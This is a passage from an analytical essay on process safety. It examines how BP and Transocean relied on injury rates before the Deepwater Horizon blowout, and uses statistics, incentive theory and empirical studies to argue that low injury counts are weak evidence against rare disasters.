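The notice alone probably would not have prevented the blowout. The American version called the Sedco 711 accident a "well control event" and left out how it had happened. Even the North Sea version mostly reminded crews to be alert and did not examine why experienced people had trusted a test over their own instruments.

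The kick on March 8 was harder to overlook, because it happened in the same well. By the time the crew noticed, 35 barrels of fluid had flowed in. In 2009, according to Transocean's statistics, its crews caught 84 percent of kicks before they reached 20 barrels. BP's rules required a report in its incident database, but the BP team leader for the well did not know this and nobody filed one. BP studied the kick as a geological problem, to better predict pressures in the rock and lose less drilling time. Transocean filed a short report that blamed abnormal pressure and proposed no changes.

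Managers knew that the crew had reacted slowly. Ten days after the kick, Transocean's rig manager emailed BP that the crew needed to get better at recognizing hazards. After the blowout, BP's team leader told the company's investigators that the crew's response on March 8 had been "very poor". In the six weeks before the disaster, an investigation could have examined why the crew was slow.

Transocean also had the figures for a useful measure of process safety. It recorded 121 well control events in 2009, of which 71 were kicks, and its annual summary included the volume of fluid that entered the well before crews responded. The same summary described gas reaching the riser as "the biggest concern". A company could have set a target for the size or duration of a kick at detection and judged its rigs by it. The Deepwater Horizon would have done poorly on that measure in March 2010.

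### What managers looked at

BP's monthly and quarterly reports contained more about process safety than the ones executives received before Texas City. The table shows some of the 2009 figures from the Maroon Book, a report BP prepared for its leaders in the Gulf of Mexico.

| Measure | BP | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Days-away-from-work case rate | 0 | 0.1 |
| Recordable injury rate | 0.9 | 0.54 |
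| Losses of containment | 26 | 2 |
| Flammable gas releases | 11 | 0 |
| Overdue inspections and tests | No figure | No figure |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | No figure | No figure |

BP had added losses of containment to its measures, as critics of its refineries wanted. But a kick counts as a loss of containment only if fluid gets out of the well. The measure worked well for refinery pipes but did not cover the main danger in drilling. The Maroon Book did not count kicks, so even a complete set of figures would have missed the one on March 8. The rows that might have shown the condition of safeguards contained no figures.

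BP's drilling managers and engineers told the CSB that audits, reviews and scorecards dealt mainly with personal safety. In the week before the blowout, the leaders of BP's drilling and completions group met to review safety trends and concentrated on injuries and deaths, according to the CSB slides. Almost all the recommendations from BP's 2007 audit of the Deepwater Horizon were about matters such as scaffolding, waste handling and tank labels.

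A five-page document was supposed to reconcile BP's safety rules with Transocean's. It covered six subjects, including fall protection, protective equipment and travel, but did not mention losing control of a well. In 2004, Transocean assessed the major hazards on the rig and rated blowouts as severe but of low or negligible likelihood. None of the assessment's 27 recommendations addressed blowouts, and 23 were about things like warning signs, protective equipment and storage lockers.

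Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had noticed the weakness of these measures. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers that the company's supposed leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. He suggested asking rig managers instead how many jobs had gone ahead without a planning discussion. This might have started useful conversations, but it would not have measured well control either.

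The Minerals Management Service, which then oversaw offshore drilling, encouraged the same priorities. It chose candidates for its safety awards mostly on personal safety. BP won nine of these awards between 1989 and 2009, and Transocean won six between 1999 and 2008. BP was a finalist for another when Macondo blew out.

### The 2010 safety bonuses

In 2009 Transocean based 20 percent of its executives' annual bonus on safety, 70 percent on financial results and 10 percent on new rigs. The safety part depended on the recordable injury rate, the number of dangerous dropped objects and a "total potential severity rate", which scored each incident by how much harm it could have done to workers.

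The company published its 2010 results in a proxy statement, a document for shareholders, dated April 1, 2011, which the CSB quotes at length. The recordable injury rate was 0.74 and the potential severity rate was 35.4, which by the usual formula would have earned 115 percent of the target for safety. Because of the deaths in the worst accident in the company's history, a board committee reduced the injury-rate portion to zero, leaving 67.4 percent. If safety still made up 20 percent of the whole bonus, this reduction cost each executive a little under 10 percent of the target bonus.

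By its own formula, Transocean had just had its "best year in safety". Its potential severity rate was 45.31 in October 2009. If that figure uses the same scale as the one for the year of the blowout, the rate improved that year, even though it was meant to capture how bad incidents could have been. The rate was based on a classification of personal injuries, so avoiding many small incidents could outweigh one catastrophe.

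After an outcry from the press, politicians and the public, Transocean's chief executive apologized, and the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead. The 2010 bonuses were paid after the accident, so they cannot have helped cause it, but they were calculated with a formula similar to the one used before it. Like the bonus plan at Texas City, the formula gave managers no reward for checking whether defenses against a major accident worked.

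### Why BP's reforms after Texas City did not prevent the blowout

After Texas City, BP announced a new set of company-wide safety rules, the Operating Management System, in 2006 and began introducing them on a large scale in 2008. The rules required managers to identify process safety hazards and reduce them. BP meant them to cover drilling as well as refining, and it reported that the system was in place in the Gulf of Mexico by December 2009.

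In practice, drilling was far behind. A senior BP manager told the CSB that his organization was "just getting started". BP's offshore staff were generally unfamiliar with the idea of managing process safety separately. The rule requiring a report on every kick dated from October 2008, but BP did not train its Gulf well site leaders on the document containing it until April 14 and 15, 2010. That was five weeks after the March kick and less than a week before the blowout.

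BP's planners also used an older method for the Macondo well, designed to make drilling more efficient. It defined a risk as anything that might interfere with the well's objectives, including cost and delay. The planners rated the loss of the well as a medium risk that might cost $1 million to $3 million, and the method required further precautions at that level only "where cost beneficial". They considered problems such as a stuck pipe and did not evaluate the barriers against a blowout.

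BP's reliance on contractors left another gap in its safety work. In January 2010 it identified loss of well control as one of the two greatest major accident risks in its Gulf drilling business, and it classed the Deepwater Horizon as high-risk. But it carried out the corresponding safety work only for drilling rigs it owned, and it owned just one in the Gulf. When BP amended its contract with Transocean in September 2009, it attached its old safety program instead of the new one. The contract did include some process safety requirements, but they were not due to take effect until September 18, 2010.

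The CSB concluded in 2012 that refineries and chemical plants had made significant progress in measuring process safety since Texas City, but that BP's and Transocean's offshore businesses had not learned the same lesson. Records it later obtained support this. BP had introduced new rules after Texas City, and some were well suited to Macondo, but they had not yet reached the people drilling the well. It is less clear that full adoption would have prevented the accident, since written rules do not ensure that a crew will interpret a strange pressure reading correctly.

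### How much the injury record contributed

The official inquiries gave injury figures different weight. The CSB's 2016 report made them a central theme, finding that BP and Transocean measured and rewarded personal safety and achieved low injury rates but did not give process safety the same attention. The National Academies agreed that a good program for preventing everyday injuries does not necessarily indicate a good one for preventing disasters, and they recommended more use of leading indicators. But they attributed the blowout to poor engineering decisions, weak training and a lack of anyone managing the whole system. They reported that the presidential commission and other inquiries likewise traced the technical failures to management that did not identify risks, pass on important information or check the effects of saving time and money.

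The difference may partly reflect the evidence investigators had. Many of the internal documents and depositions became available only from 2013, after the other major inquiries had finished. The CSB also had more reason to look for the pattern. It had already written about the pattern at Texas City, and members of Congress asked it to investigate Macondo because of its earlier work on BP.

The companies did not accept that good injury figures had been a warning sign. In July 2010 BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that injuries and deaths had been falling before the blowout, which he called "a terrible exception to that trend". But the blowout was a different kind of event from the injuries in that trend, so it could not be an exception to it. Transocean defended its safety record with the same measures it used for bonuses. It could also point to the Lloyd's Register review,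 which found that its workers saw the company's safety culture as relatively strong in some respects, although the reviewers found weaknesses in leadership.

BP later went further than Hayward had. Its investigators recommended leading and lagging indicators for well integrity, well control and critical equipment on rigs. After the 2012 hearing, a company spokesman told the Associated Press that BP had "stepped up" and developed more rigorous indicators (Insurance Journal, 2012).

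A stronger reply is that each of the failures behind the blowout can be explained without reference to injury rates. The cement was bad, people misread the test and the crew noticed the flow too late. Missed kicks were also not limited to BP or to rigs with good injury records. The Sedco 711 was working for Shell, and Transocean's well control events in 2009 involved 32 operators. Cost pressure is another explanation. BP's drilling business had cut its 2009 operating budget by about 10 percent, and one of its vice presidents had cost targets in his performance contract but no process safety goals. However, the National Academies found no specific case in which someone explicitly decided to accept more risk to save money.

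The executives' visit is the closest link between the injury record and a particular lost opportunity. According to the CSB slides, the visitors had drilling expertise but concentrated on personal safety hazards on their tour. They were on the rig the day the crew ran and misread the most important test of the well. If they had come to ask how the crew knew the well was sealed, one of them might have questioned the pressure readings. That is speculation, and visitors might have been reluctant to interfere with the crew's work whatever the purpose of their trip.

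The failure to investigate the March kick fits the same explanation less well. Nobody was hurt, and BP treated the event as a matter of geology and lost time. But the recorded reason for the missing report is that the team leader did not know the rule. There is no record of a BP or Transocean manager leaving the kick uninvestigated because of the rig's good injury record.

The evidence that injury rates influenced managers is weaker for the Deepwater Horizon than for Texas City, where a BP vice president gave improving injury rates as the reason for not intervening. The Deepwater Horizon evidence shows which subjects managers discussed, audited and rewarded, and it is reasonable to infer from this that low injury rates made them less worried about the well. It does not show that any particular decision would have been different if the rig's injury record had been worse.

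## Why a low injury count says little about rare disasters

Even if all the injury figures from Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon were accurate, managers could have learned little from them about the chance of an explosion. Disasters are so rare that a plant can run badly for years without having one, and many of their causes have nothing to do with everyday injuries. An injury count also gives a cut hand the same weight as a death. And once a low count earns praise or money, people find ways to lower it without making anyone safer.

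### A clean record is weak evidence

Managers who trusted a low injury rate could point out that no disaster had contradicted it. As an illustration, take a plant with a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year. Its equipment decays and the chance rises to 8 percent. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of five years without a disaster is:

at the low risk: 0.98⁵ = 0.90

at the high risk: 0.92⁵ = 0.66

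Five clean years are likely in either case. Dividing 0.90 by 0.66 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which measures how strongly the clean record favors the low risk over the high one. Statisticians also call this a Bayes factor. The rule for using it, as Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, set it out, is:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

A manager who first thought the two levels of risk equally likely would end with odds of 1.4 to 1, or a 58 percent probability, that the risk was still low. Statisticians often treat a ratio below 3 as barely worth mentioning. This plant would need about 17 clean years to reach 3, and about 47 to reach 20, a common threshold for strong evidence. A disaster is four times as likely in any year at the high risk, so a single one would outweigh about 22 clean years, but managers need to know the risk before a disaster happens.

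Real chemical plants face the same difficulty. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) used accident reports that American facilities must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. The average facility had 158 employees and about three recordable injuries a year. In the five years to June 1999, 15,430 facilities reported 1,970 process accidents, or about one per facility every 40 years. Rosenthal, who also served on the Baker Panel, and his colleagues concluded that a facility may be able to use its own record to check its injury program, but not its process safety system.

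Most of those accidents were far smaller than Texas City, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the event is rarer. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 0.1 percent, five years without one would be only about 1.02 times as likely as if the chance had risen to 0.4 percent.

A clean record also limits how high the risk could plausibly be. If disasters happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3 ÷ n. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Seven clean years, the length of the Deepwater Horizon's run without a lost-time injury, give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43 disasters a year. Even a rig that averaged a disaster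 every two years and four months would have a 5 percent chance of going seven years without one.

The 0.43 is a rate of disasters a year, and corresponds to a 35 percent chance of at least one disaster in a year. (The medical version of the rule gives a probability per patient, and needs more than 30 patients to be accurate.) A best estimate would be lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2 ÷ 5n, which for n = 7 years gives about 0.06 disasters a year, or one every 17 or 18 years.

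People are confident that rigs don't blow up every other year because of what they know about other rigs, not because of seven years on one rig. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using outside knowledge openly, because a deliberately cautious upper bound can mislead people who use it in later decisions. At Texas City, the relevant knowledge would have included the leaks and the broken instruments.

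A typical Transocean rig would have had about six lost-time injuries in seven years, so the chance of having none at the typical rate was about 1 in 400. The Deepwater Horizon's seven years without one therefore showed that something about its injuries, or its reporting of them, was unusual. But disasters are much rarer than injuries, so seven years without one was little evidence of whether the rig's well operations were safe.

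People in hazardous industries still mistake a clean record for proof of safety. According to *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), analysts who estimate how often process accidents occur sometimes hear in meetings that the rate is zero because the accident has never happened. The Baker Panel warned that "people can forget to be afraid" as time passes without a process accident, and that this complacency can add to the danger.

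Richard Feynman, a physicist, found similar reasoning at NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but even if the engineers were right, there was a 79 percent chance of such a record. The record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

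Some space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had returned with damaged seals in their booster rockets. Officials took the safe returns as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The damaged seals were better evidence of the risk of disaster than the safe landings were. Similarly, the overfilled tower at Texas City was better evidence of that risk than the start-ups that ended without a fire.

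### Injuries and explosions have different causes

Disasters are too rare to count, and injuries can stand in for them only if the two have enough causes in common. At an airline, for example, a baggage handler's strained back has nothing to do with the condition of the engines. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flying by an airline's lost-time injury rate.

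Rosenthal and colleagues add that the two kinds of accident develop at different speeds. Only one barrier protects against an everyday injury, and a worker in a hurry can bypass it in a moment. The barriers against a process accident often fail one after another over a long time, while the plant's output and product quality stay the same.

A simple model separates the causes that injuries and disasters share from those they do not:

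injury rate = a × c

disaster rate = b × c × d

Here a stands for everyday hazards, such as ladders and sharp edges, and b for the amount of dangerous material and energy on the site. The shared factor, c, is discipline, meaning how reliably people follow procedures, report problems and finish what they start, and d is the condition of equipment and barriers. Higher values are worse for all four, so c falls when discipline improves and d rises when equipment decays.

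The numbers in this table are illustrations. The plant starts with an injury rate of 2.0 and a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster.

| What changes | a | c | d | Injury rate | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Better supervision of all work | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Better handrails and gloves | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Money moves from maintenance to an injury campaign | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8% |

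The injury rate falls by 30 percent in each of the last three rows, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell the three cases apart. Better supervision lowers the injury and disaster rates together. Handrails and gloves prevent injuries but do not improve the condition of the pipes. In the last row, the campaign improves discipline, which makes a disaster less likely, but decaying equipment more than cancels the benefit. The chance of disaster rises whenever d grows by a larger factor than c shrinks.

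Texas City came closest to the last row. Years of maintenance cuts had already worn down the refinery when its managers expanded their program of watching for unsafe behavior in 2004. A plant's own accident record would not reveal the problem either, because explosions are too rare for anyone to detect a rise from 2 to 2.8 percent by counting them.

A modest decline in each barrier can more than double d. Suppose a disaster requires three independent barriers to be out of order at once, and each is out of order 10 percent of the time. All three are then out of order together 0.1 percent of the time. If neglect raises the figure for each barrier to 20 percent, this happens 0.8 percent of the time, or eight times as often.

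An injury campaign can also show results within months, whereas the harm from neglected equipment may appear only after the manager has left the job, as the Telos consultants suggested at Texas City.

### A count hides severity

Even if an injury count included every death, it would conceal most of the risk from disasters. Suppose that a plant has 20 minor injuries a year and a 2 percent yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. On average, the explosion accounts for 0.02 × 15, or 0.3 deaths a year. Now suppose that an injury campaign succeeds while the equipment decays:

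| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries a year | 20 | 15 |
| Yearly chance of an explosion that kills 15 | 2% | 8% |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Expected total count | 20.3 | 16.2 |

The expected count falls by a fifth while expected deaths quadruple. Managers would usually see an even larger fall, since in 92 years out of 100 there is no explosion and the count is just the 15 minor injuries. The extra 0.9 deaths a year would also be hard to notice among chance variations in minor injuries, because a count that averages 20 commonly moves up or down by four or five from year to year.

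At the plant's original level of risk, the explosion matters as much as the injuries if one death counts as much as 67 minor injuries (20 ÷ 0.3), and most people would give a death at least that much weight. But giving serious events more weight in the injury count would not solve the problem, because weights apply only to events that have happened, and in 98 years out of 100 there would be no deaths to weight. Managers have to estimate the chance of the explosion from the state of the plant and then multiply it by the harm.

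Actual accident data are just as lopsided. Among the 1,970 American process accidents that Rosenthal and colleagues describe, the average one injured about one worker, and the worst injured 67. One accident caused $219 million of the roughly $1 billion in on-site damage. Of the 6,057 members of the public who needed medical treatment but not hospital admission, 4,624 were affected by a single accident. A simple count of accidents would not show most of these differences in severity.

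### What happens when a low number earns a reward

So far we have assumed that the injury figures are honest and that managers have no reason to favor them. Bonuses for low injury rates give managers a reason both to favor the figures and to misreport them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In the main version of their model, the employee finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. If the employer pays for fewer injuries but not for sound pipes, a purely self-interested manager will spend every paid hour on reducing injuries.

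In one of their examples, factory workers who are paid per item take less care of the machines. They conclude that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. In some cases a fixed wage is better than any bonus. Another remedy is to divide the work so that the person responsible for the hard-to-measure task is not also rewarded for the easily measured one. A refinery could do this by giving barrier maintenance its own manager and budget.

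Many managers care about their equipment whether or not anyone pays them to. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) recommends that boards hire managers who already favor what the board measures badly, because the board can then safely offer them strong rewards for what it measures well.

Hopkins thinks the bonus at Texas City had a considerable effect, even though safety made up only 10 percent of it. He notes that the refinery's recordable injury rate was about a third of the industry average before the explosion. He argues that a bonus also works as praise, which can influence managers as much as the money. The low rate alone does not prove that the bonus had an effect, but it is what one would expect if employees took the target seriously.

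Urbain Bruyere (2021) describes the same pressures from his own experience in *From Zero Accidents to Safe Sustainable Production*. He managed two gas terminals in the early 2000s and later worked on BP's response to Texas City. He recalls spending more time talking to his team about a behavioral safety program than about the large quantities of gas on site. If somebody got hurt when the team was near a milestone, such as a year without a lost-time injury, they spent a great deal of time arguing about whether the injury counted. This is one manager's recollection, but he had little to gain by making himself look bad.

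Workers can also leave injuries unreported. In the model, the recorded rate is then a × c × r, where r is the share of injuries that workers report. If r falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the recorded rate falls from 2.0 to 1.4, as it did with better supervision or new handrails, but nobody is safer. The chance of disaster may even rise, because workers who hide injuries may also hide leaks.

Outsiders can discourage reporting too. A case study from H2tools, a website about hydrogen safety, describes a refinery whose owner put it up for sale. Several potential buyers challenged its high rate of near misses, and one tried to lower its bid because of that rate, although none of the near misses had been serious. Five years later, the refinery's figures for incidents and near misses had been very low for several years, and a new manager was pleased to see them reach zero. Better operation could explain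 some of the drop, but staff had also learned from the sale that reporting near misses could lower the refinery's price.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) calculated how far chance alone can move the recordable rate, which they call TRIR. If 100 full-time workers have one recordable injury in a year, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. With 2,500 workers and a recorded rate of 1.0, the range is still 0.68 to 1.48. A site that size could report an improvement from 1.2 to 1.0 and pay bonuses for it when the difference was due only to chance.

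### Why a high injury rate is still a warning

These arguments show that injury rates can mislead, not that they are always useless. How useful they are depends largely on how much c, the shared discipline, differs from one plant to another. Because the factors multiply, it is convenient to work with their logarithms, which add. If the factors vary independently, the correlation between the logarithms of the two rates is:

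V(c) ÷ √[(V(a) + V(c)) × (V(b) + V(c) + V(d))]

where V is the variance of each factor's logarithm, a measure of how much it differs between plants. If all four vary equally, the correlation is 0.41. If c has three times the spread of each of the others, it rises to 0.86, and injury rates become a good guide to disaster risk. If c has only a third of their spread, it falls to 0.07. The correlation can even turn negative if plants pay for better discipline by neglecting equipment.

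An injury rate may therefore be more useful for comparing very different plants than for following one plant over time. A badly run plant and a well-run one may differ greatly in discipline. Within a single plant, discipline may change slowly while a new campaign to reduce injuries or a maintenance cut quickly changes the other factors. Managers at Texas City relied mainly on comparisons over time when they took a falling rate as good news.

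A sudden rise in injuries, however, can reveal a change in discipline. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how the chemical company DuPont reorganized in the mid-1980s to become more competitive and gave safety less emphasis. In one of its most safety-conscious departments, injuries that caused someone to miss a day's work rose from one or two a year to 10 in the first half of 1987. Employees had come to think that safety mattered less and were tempted to keep equipment running despite minor problems. Rosenthal and colleagues speculate that process barriers also weakened.

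They also suggest that good injury performance might be necessary but not sufficient for good process safety. A plant that cannot get people to wear harnesses probably cannot get them to test alarms either, but getting them to wear harnesses does not mean that anyone is testing the alarms. In 2006 they thought the facts did not support the popular claim that injury rates are no guide to major hazards. The evidence since then is mixed. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable rates and deaths in construction, but *Safety Metrics*, an article in the British trade magazine SHP, cites American mining research in which injury measures helped predict deaths.

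If poor discipline and poor equipment can each make a plant dangerous, a high injury rate should alarm managers more than a low one should reassure them. Suppose discipline is poor at 200 of 1,000 plants, and 30 percent of the other 800 have poor equipment. Plants with good discipline record a low injury rate 80 percent of the time. Plants with poor discipline do so 30 percent of the time, because of luck, light work or hidden injuries.

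| | Low recorded rate | High recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor discipline (dangerous) | 60 | 140 |
| Good discipline, poor equipment (dangerous) | 192 | 48 |
| Good discipline, sound equipment | 448 | 112 |
| Share that are dangerous | 36% | 63% |

Without injury figures, a manager would put the chance that a plant is dangerous at 44 percent. A high injury rate raises that chance to 63 percent, while a low rate reduces it only to 36 percent. Most of the dangerous plants with low rates have good discipline and bad equipment, and bad equipment does not show up in injury figures. A low rate is also weak evidence of safety because 70 percent of plants have one.

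Pressure to report fewer injuries makes a low rate even less reassuring. If plants with poor discipline recorded a low rate 60 percent of the time instead of 30, then 41 percent of the plants with low rates would be dangerous, almost the same as among all 1,000. Among plants with high rates, the share would still be higher, at 53 percent. A high rate would therefore be a good reason to inspect a plant, though it would not prove that the plant was dangerous, since the work might involve more manual labor or the staff might report more honestly.

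## Studies that test whether injury rates track major accidents

Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon both had low injury rates before their disasters, and Esso had a good record before Longford. Investigators write their reports after disasters, so these cases can't show how many sites with low injury rates never had one. They therefore can't establish that injury rates are unrelated to major hazards.

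Suppose that 700 of 1,000 plants have low injury rates. If injury rates had no connection with disasters, 70 percent of disasters would happen at those plants. If a disaster were twice as likely at a plant with a high rate, the rate would be a useful warning, but 700 ÷ (700 + 2 × 300), or 54 percent, of disasters would still happen at plants with low rates. The chance that all three disasters would happen at low-rate plants is 34 percent if there is no connection and 16 percent if a high rate doubles the risk. The three cases therefore favor "no connection" by only about two to one. They are weaker evidence than even that ratio suggests, because safety writers often choose to discuss these disasters for their good injury records.

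A single disaster at a site with a low injury rate can disprove that a low rate guarantees safety, and company documents can show how managers used the rate. Measuring how closely injuries and major accidents are related requires data from many sites, including those that had no accident. Ideally, the injury figures should come from before the accidents, since a disaster can change how people work and what they report. Researchers also have to account for the amount of dangerous material at each site.

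The hardest requirement to meet is having enough major accidents to study. The safety researcher Linda Bellamy works with a database of all the reportable accidents that Dutch authorities have investigated. In *The use of the STORYBUILDER database* (2018), she counted more than 30,000 occupational accidents between 1998 and 2014, but only 330 major-hazard leaks between 2004 and 2018. About a tenth of the leaks were serious enough to report to the European Union.

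### Injuries and chemical accidents at 1,086 American facilities

The most direct test is *Linking OII and RMP∗Info Data* (2007), by Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues. The group included Isadore Rosenthal of the Baker Panel and a statistician from OSHA. They observed that practitioners disagreed about whether everyday safety and major accident prevention went together, and that neither side seemed to have tested its belief.

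The researchers combined two sets of government records for 1996 to 2000. OSHA had collected injury and illness rates, and the Environmental Protection Agency had collected accident histories from 15,219 facilities that stored large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals. The agencies did not use common identification numbers, so the researchers had to match facilities by name and address. They matched 1,086 facilities, which had 404 employees on average.

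| Type of chemical accident | Facilities that had one | Their average injury rate | Average rate at the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured someone | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Caused a death, $100,000 or more in damage, environmental harm, or an evacuation or order to stay indoors | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

The facilities in the second row had injury rates 24 percent lower than the others. The type of work explains most of this difference, so it is weak evidence that a low injury rate is a bad sign. Poultry plants have many injuries and relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large amounts of such chemicals.

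To allow for this, the researchers gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times the threshold amount for reporting to the government would have to double to reach the largest amount on site, then added up the counts. A facility with four times the threshold amount of one chemical and twice the threshold amount of another would score 2 + 1, or 3. They then compared facilities with similar scores.

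After this adjustment, they found no statistically significant connection between injury rates and either type of accident. Facilities with very high injury rates, above 10, seemed more likely to have a chemical accident that injured someone, but a pattern at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in seven. They saw the same possible pattern in separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers, but it was not significant in either group.

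Elliott and colleagues concluded that their data did not support the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of chemical accidents, and gave limited support to the idea that a high rate means a higher risk. Rosenthal had suggested a year earlier that good injury performance might be necessary but not sufficient for process safety, and this result neither confirms nor rules that out.

The study would probably have found a strong connection between injury rates and accidents, but it could easily have missed a modest one, especially after the adjustment for hazard. A rough calculation illustrates this by dividing the facilities into two equal groups by injury rate. If accidents that injured someone were twice as likely in the group with higher rates, about 63 of the 95 facilities that had one would be in that group and 32 in the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If they were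 only 30 percent more likely, the split would be about 54 to 41, which chance produces often.

The study had other limits. It used injury and accident data from the same five years, so some injury figures may date from after the accident. Only 35 of the matched facilities were petroleum refineries. The hazard score reflects how much of a chemical a site holds, but not the temperature or pressure at which the site handles it.

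A worker hurt in a chemical accident also counts toward the injury rate, which should by itself create a slight positive correlation between accidents and injury rates. This overlap is too small to matter much, because a facility of average size and injury rate would have about 14 injuries a year anyway.

### Injuries and deaths in construction and mining

Deaths at work are more common than explosions, so researchers can more easily test whether injury rates track deaths than whether they track explosions. Studies of deaths provide little direct evidence about process safety, but they do test the belief that fewer minor accidents mean fewer serious ones.

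Hallowell and colleagues obtained 15 years of monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. For each company, they built a statistical model from its past injury rates and tested how well the model predicted other months. The best model predicted the recorded rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, and they described the rate as 96 to 98 percent random. They needed at least 100 months of data, more than eight years, to make reasonable predictions. They also found no association between changes in the injury rate and deaths.

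They describe this as evidence that fatal and minor accidents have different causes, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. They don't give the number of deaths or the size of any effect, and they refer readers to co-author Rico Salas's doctoral dissertation for the details of the analysis. If there were few deaths, the study could have missed a real connection with injuries.

The "96 to 98 percent" figure also doesn't rule out lasting differences in safety between companies. A company's injury rate can vary widely from month to month even if its workers are consistently safer than a competitor's.

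The paper also appears to misstate the size of its data set. It reports 3.26 trillion hours, which would mean about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies. If the correct figure is 3.26 billion, the average would be a more plausible 11,000 workers per company. The error would not affect the arithmetic on chance variation, which does not depend on the companies' data.

By contrast, injury measures helped predict deaths in the American mining research that SHP cites. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health did this research with a very large data set. The magazine's article otherwise describes injury rates as unreliable because companies misclassify injuries and leave some unreported.

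### How much of an injury rate is chance

Consider a site where people work 500,000 hours a year, equivalent to 250 full-time employees. It records five injuries, so its rate is 5 × 200,000 ÷ 500,000, or 2.0. Suppose that this is also the true long-run rate and that nothing about the site changes. If injuries happen independently, the chance of exactly k injuries next year follows the Poisson distribution:

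P(k) = e^(−5) × 5^k ÷ k!

| Injuries next year | Recorded rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.2 or lower | 26.5% |
| 4 to 6 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 49.7% |
| 7 or more | 2.8 or higher | 23.8% |

In half of all years, the recorded rate would therefore rise or fall by at least 40 percent through chance alone.

In practice, the manager has to estimate the true rate from only five injuries. The exact 95 percent Poisson interval for a count of five is 1.62 to 11.67, which corresponds to a rate between 0.65 and 4.67. The site could be about three times as safe as its recorded rate implies, or less than half as safe. Hallowell and colleagues give a slightly narrower range, 0.85 to 4.68, because they use an approximation that is less accurate for small counts.

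Comparing two years is harder still, because both figures are uncertain. Suppose the site goes from five injuries one year to none the next. If the true rate was the same in both years, each injury was equally likely to fall in either year, so the chance that all five fell in the same year is 1 in 16. Statisticians usually call a difference significant only if that chance is 1 in 20 or less, so even a drop to zero injuries would narrowly fail the test.

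Only very large companies can detect small changes in their injury rates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 2.0 to 1.6 between one year and the next, a company would need about 350 injuries in the first year. At a rate of 2.0, that means 35 million hours of work, or about 17,600 full-time workers, roughly ten times BP's own workforce at Texas City. A company that wanted to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 would need about 300 million hours, according to Hallowell and colleagues.

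If injury rates vary mostly by chance, they will not track major accidents even where the hazards behind them are closely connected. This is a serious problem for studies that follow companies from month to month, but less so for comparisons between very different sites. In the study by Elliott and colleagues, chance would typically move one year's rate by about 0.9 in either direction at a facility of average size and injury rate. The standard deviation of rates across all the facilities was 4.67, so most of the differences between them were probably real, although chance mattered more at small facilities. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the study found no clear connection.

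### Does the accident triangle hold?

Heinrich's 300:29:1 ratio is poorly supported. He worked from insurance data, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. An accident that hurts nobody rarely leads to an injury claim, so claims records could not have supplied the 300 accidents without injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for Indian intensive care units, notes that people often call the ratio a law, but it was only an estimate.

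Heinrich also estimated that unsafe acts caused 88 percent of injuries and near misses. Managers at Texas City gave a similar figure, 90 percent, in 2001. Such figures depend heavily on who assigns the cause. A supervisor can easily see that a worker reached into a machine, but may not ask why the machine's design allowed it.

Later writers disagree about whether the top of the triangle is a major injury (*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents*) or a death (*A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*). Researchers cannot properly test the ratio until they settle this.

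The general idea has some support, however. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work by Marshall and colleagues as confirming the theory for occupational accidents. Dutch figures also seem to fit the triangle at first. In *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009*, Bellamy, Manuel and Oh (2014) examined 23,030 accidents that caused death, permanent injury or hospitalization. Between 1998 and 2009, the number of victims fell by 21 percent and deaths fell by 26 percent. Each year there were 23 to 31 victims for each death.

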